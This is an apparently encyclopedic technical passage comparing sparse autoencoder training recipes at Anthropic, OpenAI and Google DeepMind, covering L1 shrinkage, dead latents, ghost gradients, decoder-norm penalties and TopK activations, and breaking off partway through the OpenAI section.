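# Sparse autoencoder designs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

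## What a sparse autoencoder is and which design choices the labs faced

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers read out of a language model and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to break neural networks into understandable parts to explain how they compute their outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all build large language models, published influential but different methods for training SAEs between October 2023 and July 2024.

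### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, one per neuron, so its activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Interpreting this vector one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one 512-neuron layer and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

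The usual explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference stays low. Elhage and colleagues said they did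 not know how far the result carries over to real networks. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition from an SAE would be useful even if some of a model's computation did not fit this explanation.

If superposition holds, finding the features requires recovering a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter vector. This problem generally has infinitely many solutions, and it becomes tractable only because the solution of interest is sparse, with nearly every entry at zero. Even then, the exact version is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and settled on the SAE, a weaker approximation, because it scales to billions of examples and because a stronger method might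 find features that the language model itself cannot access.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ hidden units, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call these hidden units latents, to keep them apart from features, the concepts that people hope the latents capture. (Anthropic's papers use "feature" for both.) The SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

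$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a score for each latent, called the pre-activation, by multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by that latent's row of weights and adding a bias. An activation function $\sigma$ then turns these scores into activations $f_i$, most of which are zero. In the 2023 design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ over the active latents. Some versions also subtract $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ from the input before encoding. This changes training a little, but the subtraction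 can be absorbed into the encoder's bias afterwards.

The encoder and decoder have separate weights because they serve different purposes. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which helped the SAE distinguish similar features.

They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer. One successful example is a latent for Arabic script, from an SAE with 4,096 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a search through the neurons would have missed this latent.

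Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write it in a form general enough to cover the designs of all three labs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on using too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The last term is optional and covers extras such as reviving unused latents. Some pressure towards sparsity is essential. Without it, a ReLU SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could assign one latent to the positive half of each axis and one to the negative half. This would copy every input exactly but reveal nothing new about it.

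### L0, L1 and shrinkage

The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents active on a token, which papers usually report as an average over many tokens. L1 is the sum of the activations' sizes. If four latents have activations 3, 0, 0.5 and 0, then L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5.

Researchers care about L0, but ordinary gradient descent cannot minimise it. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight to move that weight a small step downhill, and L0 has no slope to follow. Lowering an activation from 3 to 2.9, or even to 0.1, leaves the count of active latents unchanged. The count changes only when the activation reaches zero, where it drops abruptly by one, so the slope is undefined. L1 penalises each active latent in proportion to its activation, so there is always a downhill direction. Bricken and colleagues therefore used L1 instead.

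The substitution has a side effect. Take an SAE with a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2, and let $a$ be its activation. With $\lambda = 1$ the loss is

$$(2 - a)^2 + a$$

The slope of the loss is $-2(2-a) + 1$, which is zero at $a = 1.5$. The loss there is $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$, lower than the loss of 2 at the correct answer, $a = 2$. Training therefore settles on an underestimate even though a perfect reconstruction is available, an effect called shrinkage. For a true value $v$, the best activation is $v - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Every activation that stays above zero loses the same amount, which is a larger fraction of a weak activation than of a strong one. With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 1 becomes 0.5, the example used in the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and a true value of 0.4 becomes zero.

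An L0 penalty would not cause this shrinkage. If the penalty were a flat 1 for any non-zero activation, the best choice would be exactly $a = 2$, since reducing the activation to a smaller non-zero value would not lower the penalty. The shrinkage comes from using L1 in place of L0 rather than from sparsity itself. Scaling the activations back up after training does not necessarily fix the problem, because an SAE trained under L1 may also have learned worse directions.

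In one set of runs on a one-layer model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average L0 from about 100 to 20 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13. Sparser SAEs reconstruct less well, so two designs can only be compared fairly at the same sparsity. Papers do this with a sparsity-fidelity curve, which plots reconstruction quality against L0.

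A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not guarantee a more interpretable SAE. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible input, but it would reveal no structure.

### Dead and dense latents

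Average L0 also doesn't show how activity is spread across latents. Bricken and colleagues measure this with density, the fraction of tokens on which a latent has a non-zero activation. Latents with very low or very high density tend to be problematic.

A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives its weights no gradient, and it may never activate again without intervention. The cut-off for counting a latent as dead varies between studies. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps without an activation, or about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size. Gao and colleagues, and Anthropic from April 2024, used 10 million. A latent that activates once in 50 million tokens could count as alive under the older rule and dead under the newer one, so percentages of dead latents from different papers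 may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, which wasted computation and made reconstruction substantially worse.

A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the threshold at more than 10% in the JumpReLU paper. A comparison that Anthropic published in June 2024 also counts latents active on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens. Dense latents are not necessarily errors, even though SAEs are based on the idea that features are rare. A language model might well represent a few things on most tokens.

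### Four choices

Every SAE needs a rule for which latents can be active on a given token. A ReLU activates any latent with a positive pre-activation, which produces false positives because interference can push the pre-activation slightly above zero when the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false positives but reduces the true activations by the same amount, which also causes shrinkage. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK, an activation function from the k-sparse autoencoders of 2013 that keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations. DeepMind first added a separate gate to the encoder and later used JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each latent. All three methods separate the decision that a latent is active from the estimate of how strongly it is active.

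Another design choice is the sparsity penalty. The options include L1, other smooth proxies for L0, and L0 itself, for which DeepMind's JumpReLU training uses a substitute gradient. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ already fixes the number of active features.

An L1 penalty works only if the design accounts for the length of the decoder directions. Halving a latent's activations and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves that latent's L1 penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without making anything sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Anthropic's update of April 2024 let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation by its direction's length inside the penalty. An L0 penalty doesn't have this problem, because halving an activation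 does not change the number of active latents. McDougall and colleagues nevertheless kept unit-length directions in an L0-penalised design in 2025, although they were no longer needed for this purpose.

Finally, the labs needed a way to prevent dead latents. Methods include careful initialisation, extra loss terms that give dead latents a gradient, and resampling, which periodically resets dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

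These choices interact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed resampling to avoid dead latents when they trained Gated SAEs with the original L1 penalty, but not after they switched to the penalty weighted by decoder length. Comparing two complete designs therefore cannot show, on its own, which choice made the difference.

### The main publications

Academic and independent work ran alongside that of the labs. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, for instance, developed the approach in parallel with Anthropic. The labs' own designs appeared in this order:

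- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic train ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder directions.
- April 2024: Anthropic moves to the penalty weighted by decoder length. In the same month Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind introduce the Gated SAE.
- June 2024: Gao and colleagues at OpenAI publish TopK SAEs, including one with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Anthropic tests TopK and Gated SAEs against its own design.
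- July 2024: Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind replace the gate with JumpReLU and penalise L0 directly.
- January 2025: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a JumpReLU recipe with a smooth penalty based on the tanh function and a small loss on inactive latents.
- December 2025: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a suite of interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, built on JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty that steers L0 towards a target.

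Three explanations could account for the differences between these recipes. The labs may disagree about what makes a good SAE, for example about how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for interpretable latents. Each lab may instead have kept what its existing code, hardware and tuned settings made easy. Or the designs may have converged, leaving mostly one method under several names.

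## Anthropic's L1 recipes and the decoder-norm penalty

Between October 2023 and April 2024, Anthropic replaced most of its training recipe but kept the ReLU encoder and the L1 penalty. It made most of the changes to lower the training loss and keep latents alive as the SAEs grew.

### The 2023 recipe

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages, collected the activation vectors of its 512 neurons at 250 tokens in each passage, and shuffled the vectors so that every training batch mixed many texts. They trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors, using each vector once. Their impression was that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

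This SAE subtracts the decoder bias from its input before encoding, because SAEs without the subtraction had failed on toy problems whose data had a constant offset. In the paper's loss, the reconstruction error is an average over the 512 entries of the vector, while later Anthropic work uses the sum, so the values of $\lambda$ look very different. The paper's largest SAE used 0.004, which corresponds to about 2 when the error is a sum. (Later work also rescales the inputs, so even this conversion is rough.)

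Every decoder direction has length 1. To enforce this, Bricken and colleagues removed the part of each gradient that pointed along the decoder direction before taking the training step. This gave a small but real reduction in the loss compared with letting the step change the lengths and then resetting them. Adam, the standard optimiser that the team used, keeps running averages of past gradients, and with resetting alone those averages include movements that have been undone.

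The recipe's remedy for dead latents was resampling. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of one million steps, the procedure finds every dead latent and restarts it:

1. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
2. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
3. Set the latent's decoder direction to that input, scaled to length 1.
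4. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its encoder bias to zero.
5. Clear the optimiser's running averages for the weights that have changed.

The restarted latent is weakly active on inputs that the SAE currently reconstructs badly. Its encoder weights are kept small because a strongly active restarted latent would disturb the latents that already work. Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when the team resampled too often.

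Bricken and colleagues did not carefully test each part on its own. They had added the parts at different times, and the parts can interact. They offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for the parts instead.

### How well it worked

The paper mostly analyzes an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups, so the results below describe the remaining 89%.

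Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from across the range of activation strengths, because many neurons look interpretable when only their strongest activations are shown. He scored each out of 14, based on his confidence in an explanation and how well the examples fitted it. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small, with 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

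Automated ratings also favoured the latents. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. But a control experiment showed a weakness in automated rating. The team shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude used its explanations to predict activations, the median score was higher for this SAE than for the real one, although Jermyn's ratings put the real one ahead. Many of the control SAE's latents were active on one particular token, which made them trivially easy to explain.

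To check whether the latents were specific to one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random seed and trained a separate SAE on it. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

They also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. They scored this on a scale where 100% means no harm and 0% means as much harm as setting the activations to zero. The 4,096-latent SAE scored 79%, and one with 131,072 latents scored 94.5%. These scores probably overstate the SAEs' quality, because zeroing a whole layer is an unusually harsh baseline. In informal experiments, transformers trained from scratch with a much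 smaller layer scored similarly high.

Larger SAEs also had more specific latents. An SAE with 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One with 4,096 latents had three, including one that was active mainly on base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected. One with 16,384 had many more. Results like these gave Anthropic a reason to build much larger SAEs, where dead latents became a more serious problem.

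### Ghost gradients

In an earlier replication outside Anthropic, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda found that about 60% of his latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that the ones he looked at were not interpretable. His cut-off was a hundred times looser than the original paper's, so his 60% is not directly comparable with its 7%. He suggested that the difference might arise because he restarted dead latents with fresh random weights, a simpler method than Anthropic's. Oddly, the encoder weights of nearly all these rare latents pointed in the same direction.

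In February 2024 Anthropic offered an explanation for why failing latents share an encoder direction. When a latent that has not yet found a useful decoder direction activates, it adds to the L1 penalty without reducing the error, so training makes it less active. Its encoder weights on most neurons fall towards zero. However, some neurons are weakly active on all text, and subtracting the decoder bias gives the encoder a steady non-zero input from each of them. Training can give those neurons weights opposite in sign to their inputs, which lowers the latent's pre-activation on every token, as a negative bias would. All the failing latents therefore end up with the same weights. On this account the shared direction has no meaning of its own, and the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty suppresses latents before they become useful.

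By then Anthropic already had a replacement for resampling. In January 2024 Anthropic introduced ghost gradients (or "ghost grads"), an extra loss term that gives dead latents a gradient on every training step. It counts a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without an activation, and works as follows:

1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the residual, the part of the input that the reconstruction misses.
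2. Run the SAE again with the dead latents only, using an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential is always positive and always has a positive slope, so every dead latent produces an output and receives a gradient.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and the residual, rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

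The gradient turns the dead latents towards the residual, the part of the input that the live latents don't reconstruct. Because the dead latents' combined output is always shorter than the residual, the gradient also tends to raise their pre-activations until they become positive and the latents activate under the normal ReLU.

SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents and often none. At the same number of live latents, they did at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation, which Anthropic considered acceptable because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. A smaller SAE with ghost gradients often took less computation to get the same number of live latents.

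In February Anthropic reported a bug in its ghost gradients code that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so that the extra loss applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The method had helped a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger ones showed little difference, and the team said that it did not understand well when or why ghost gradients worked. A note on the January post now says that Anthropic's views have changed and refers readers to the March 2024 update, where Anthropic explained that several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference after other changes and bug fixes. The better training set-up mostly removed the need for ghost gradients, which had solved a problem specific to the earlier one.

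### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic published the new set-up in April 2024. Its loss for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

where $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ is the length of latent $i$'s decoder direction. The decoder directions can now have any length. The SAE also no longer subtracts the decoder bias from its input.

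Before training, the recipe multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average activation vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size. Anthropic wanted a given value of $\lambda$ to have the same effect for different language models. Without this step, if every input doubled and the reconstruction scaled with it, the squared error would quadruple but the L1 penalty would only double, so the same $\lambda$ would give the penalty half as much weight relative to the error.

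The decoder directions start random, with a short length that the team says it chose "in an unprincipled way" (0.1 usually works). The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, so each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction. So at first, a latent activates only when the input has a positive component along the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. This makes its first contributions likely to improve the reconstruction, and so makes the latent less likely to die.

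The penalty starts at zero and rises steadily to its final value over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 steps in a default run of 200,000. Anthropic gave no reason for this, but it fits the February diagnosis because it gives latents time to find a useful direction before the penalty starts to suppress them. A reasonable default for the final $\lambda$ is 5. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls to zero over the last 20% of the run. With batches of 4,096, a default run uses about 820 million activation vectors, a tenth of the number in the 2023 paper.

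The recipe uses no resampling or ghost gradients. Anthropic said it did not need them because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, where a dead latent is one that has not activated in 10 million samples. It reported no problems with SAEs of up to several million latents. At large sizes, the 2023 recipe had often led to a higher loss, many dead latents, or many nearly identical latents.

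### What the decoder length does in the penalty

Anthropic believed that the free decoder lengths and the new penalty were together the most important change. The weighting closes the loophole described earlier, in which shorter activations and longer decoder directions lower a plain L1 penalty. Take a latent with activation 4 and a decoder direction of length 1, let $\lambda = 5$, then halve its encoder weights and bias and double its decoder direction:

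| | Activation | Decoder length | Size of contribution | Plain L1 penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| After | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The same works for any positive factor $c$. If we divide the encoder weights and bias by $c$, the ReLU's output also shrinks by $c$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z/c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)/c$. Multiplying the decoder direction by $c$ then restores the original contribution:

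$$\frac{f_i}{c}\cdot c\,\mathbf{d}_i = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If $f_i$ is divided by $c$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is multiplied by $c$, the plain penalty becomes $\lambda f_i/c$, while the weighted penalty is $\lambda\,(f_i/c)(c\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2)$, in which $c$ cancels. The weighted penalty is therefore proportional to the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, regardless of how that size is split between encoder and decoder.

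The 2023 recipe had closed the same loophole by fixing every decoder direction's length at 1. Setting $c = 1/\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ for each latent in an SAE with free lengths gives every decoder direction length 1, leaves the output unchanged, and turns the weighted penalty into a plain L1 penalty. The two versions can therefore reach the same losses, and the best possible SAE is the same for both. Anthropic does this rescaling after training to make its SAEs simpler to analyse.

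Any advantage of the April version must therefore come from how training proceeds. Gradient descent takes different steps when the decoder vectors' lengths are free to change, and the gradients don't have to be corrected to keep those lengths fixed. It is hard to say how much of the improvement this explains, because Anthropic had not tested every change separately and thought some parts of the recipe might be unnecessary.

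### One loss as the yardstick

Anthropic published results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on small language models. The table gives the results for a four-layer model. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The MLP is the part of a layer that contains its neurons.

| Activations | $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalized MSE | Prediction loss recovered |
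|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Residual stream | 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |
| MLP | 2 | 264 | 0.07 | 97% |
| MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.13 | 93% |
| MLP | 10 | 26 | 0.18 | 88% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 on the residual stream removes almost three quarters of the active latents and increases the error by more than half. The table also shows that at $\lambda = 2$, an SAE on the MLP uses more than three times as many latents per token as one on the residual stream of the same model. Input scaling makes the units comparable, but the number of active latents at a given $\lambda$ still depends on the data.

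Sparsity and error trade off against each other, so it isn't obvious whether a change to the recipe is an improvement. OpenAI and DeepMind compared designs at equal L0. Anthropic mainly looked at the training loss, the weighted sum of error and L1. It adopted a change if the loss fell consistently by at least 1% across different values of $\lambda$, SAE sizes and language models, or if the loss stayed about the same and the recipe became simpler.

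It argued against relying on L0 because L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. This can happen when many very weak activations disappear, which hardly changes the reconstruction or the L1. A comparison at equal L0 could therefore favour one of two SAEs that are otherwise almost the same.

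Having one number to minimise also let Anthropic plan how to use its compute. In a scaling study from the same update, Anthropic used error plus 5 times L1 as the loss for SAEs on the residual stream of a four-layer model. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows a large SAE trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. The team trained SAEs with many combinations of the two to find the lowest loss for each budget. The trends looked similar with other weights on L1, or with L0 in place of L1.

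Losses with different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable, so the loss cannot be used to choose $\lambda$. Anthropic chose it by looking at which SAEs had the most useful latents for later analysis. The team also warned that the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale, and it described the April work as an effort to lower the loss that "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had looked for a better measure and tried one based on information theory, by which the SAE that described the data most compactly would have ranked highest, but the results did not generally match their own sense of which latents were interpretable.

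### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the recipe to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was its medium-sized model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose the residual stream because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold the most abstract features.

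The team planned the runs with the same kind of scaling study. The lowest loss for a given compute budget fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same proportion. As the budget grew, the best number of latents and the best number of training steps both increased, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell, and the team extrapolated that trend to choose learning rates for the largest runs.

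All three SAEs used $\lambda = 5$. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (a normalized MSE of at most 0.35). The share of dead latents was very different from April's. By the same test of 10 million tokens, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

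The April figure of under 1% was therefore true of the SAEs Anthropic had trained by then, but not of much larger SAEs on a much larger model. Even in the 4-million-latent SAE, whose size was within the range Anthropic had described in April as free of problems, a third of the latents were dead. About 22 million latents in the largest SAE used computation but did not activate on any of the 10 million tokens in the test. A few of them may have represented things too rare to appear in those tokens, but the test cannot distinguish these from latents that never learned anything. Anthropic had already named one possible cause in the April update, which is that the reconstruction error at the start of training rises with the number of latents. It thought this could cause trouble in very large SAEs.

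The larger SAEs still had more live latents, with roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million across the three sizes. Between the two largest SAEs, the total number of latents grew eightfold, while the number of live latents grew a little over fourfold. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

The evidence for these SAEs came from inspecting their latents. One latent in the largest SAE activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its observed maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. A latent in the smallest SAE activated on many kinds of programming errors but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made Claude report an error in correct code.

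Examples like these are hand-picked, so Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents from the smallest SAE with 100 random neurons. A newer Claude model could explain and predict the latents' activations significantly better than the neurons'. This counts in favour of SAEs over neurons, but it doesn't show that an L1 penalty gives better latents than other SAE designs, because they tested no other kind of SAE.

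Text generally fitted a latent's description less well as the latent's activation fell. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Setting activations below a threshold to zero could reduce this problem without making the reconstruction much worse. Two months later, DeepMind built a learned threshold of this kind into JumpReLU.

### Shrinkage

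The new penalty did nothing about shrinkage, and Anthropic listed it among the problems still to solve. Take the earlier example of a single latent that has to reproduce the number 2 with $\lambda = 1$. If its activation is $f$ and its decoder length is $\ell$, the loss is now

$$(2 - f\ell)^2 + f\ell$$

Substituting $a = f\ell$ gives the same loss as before, $(2-a)^2 + a$, so the best contribution is still 1.5 instead of 2. Although the decoder length is unconstrained, increasing it cannot recover the lost quarter because the penalty rises with it.

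Judging SAEs by their training loss makes shrinkage harder to remove. Underestimated activations give a lower loss than correct ones, so a change that removed the shrinkage would look worse. Anthropic's rule for accepting changes could improve an L1 recipe, but it was badly suited to deciding whether to give up L1.

In February 2024 Anthropic said that shrinkage was probably part of the reason its SAEs recovered less of the language model's performance than the team had hoped. It had already tried a tanh-shaped penalty that spares strong activations, but set it aside because the latents were harder to interpret. The April update suggested fine-tuning the SAE after training to restore the lost strength, but the published recipe did not include this step.

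In June 2024 Anthropic compared TopK and Gated SAEs with its own SAEs at equal L0 and found that both reconstructed activations much better, even though it had spent less effort tuning them. By January 2025 its recipe included techniques borrowed from DeepMind's JumpReLU work. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, describes this recipe in full.

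## OpenAI's TopK autoencoders and scaling laws

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE design that fixes the number of active latents inside the encoder instead of using a sparsity penalty. They trained on squared error, so they had no $\lambda$ to tune and no L1 shrinkage to correct. They used the design to measure how reconstruction improves as SAEs grow, and trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

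### Keeping the k largest

The TopK rule comes from research on images. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) tested how much sparsity could achieve by itself, because other methods of the time combined it with special activation functions, sampling steps and several penalties. They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. For each image, they kept the $k$ hidden units with the highest values and set the rest to zero. Their encoder reused the decoder's weights, and this selection was the only non-linear step.

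Gao and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder separate weights. In the notation of the earlier sections, their SAE and its loss are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}))$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

Suppose four latents have pre-activations 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, and $k = 2$. TopK outputs 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0, whereas a ReLU would keep all four values. TopK would keep a pre-activation of 0.9 on another token if it were among the two largest. Only the latents kept on a token receive a gradient from that token's reconstruction error.

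TopK can keep a negative value when fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive. OpenAI's code also applies a ReLU to prevent this, but the ReLU made no visible difference to training because the $k$ largest values were almost always positive.

It isn't obvious that a single pass through the encoder can pick the right latents. Makhzani and Frey proved that it can when the dictionary directions overlap little enough. Assume that the input is an exact sum of $k$ directions of length 1, with strengths between $z_k$ (the weakest) and $z_1$ (the strongest), and let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. Each pre-activation is the latent's true strength plus interference from the other active latents. A latent that belongs in the sum therefore scores at least $z_k - k\mu z_1$, and one that doesn't scores at most $k\mu z_1$. The right latents win whenever

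$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

With 32 equally strong latents, this requires $\mu$ to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. SAEs on language models can't meet that condition at the usual sizes. For example, among 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.036. The theorem covers the worst case, so TopK may still select the right latents most of the time, but the argument for using it on language models has to rest on experiments.

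### OpenAI's reasons for TopK

TopK removes the penalty that causes shrinkage. In the earlier example of one latent that has to reproduce the number 2, the loss becomes $(2-a)^2$, so the best activation is 2 instead of 1.5.

TopK also sets the sparsity directly, so $k = 32$ means 32 active latents whichever part of the model the SAE is trained on. With an L1 penalty, the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and finds out how many latents are active only after training the SAE. In Anthropic's April 2024 results, the same $\lambda$ gave very different numbers of active latents on different parts of one model.

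TopK runs are easier to compare because $k$ sets L0 directly. If two TopK SAEs have the same size and the same $k$, the one with the lower error is better at reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues compared TopK with other designs at an L0 of 128, they had to estimate the other designs' errors by interpolating between runs, because those designs can't hit a chosen L0 exactly.

L0 cannot drift in a TopK SAE, so Anthropic's objection that L0 is unstable doesn't apply to comparisons between two TopK SAEs. Each lab judged its changes by the loss its own design minimises, so the labs' different views of L0 come partly from the designs they had already chosen.

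Some later researchers adopted TopK for its simplicity. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a study of how a language model's internal representations develop during training, uses OpenAI's equations almost unchanged, citing ease of training and better reconstruction. It treats the number of latents and $k$ as the only two settings that control the SAE.

Gao and colleagues gave two more reasons for using TopK. In their tests, TopK SAEs reconstructed better than ReLU SAEs at equal L0. TopK also zeroes weak activations, which are often the ones that fit a latent's description worst.

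TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token. In support of this view, they found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, possibly because the residual stream holds more features by then. If so, a fixed $k$ is too large early in a passage and too small later on.

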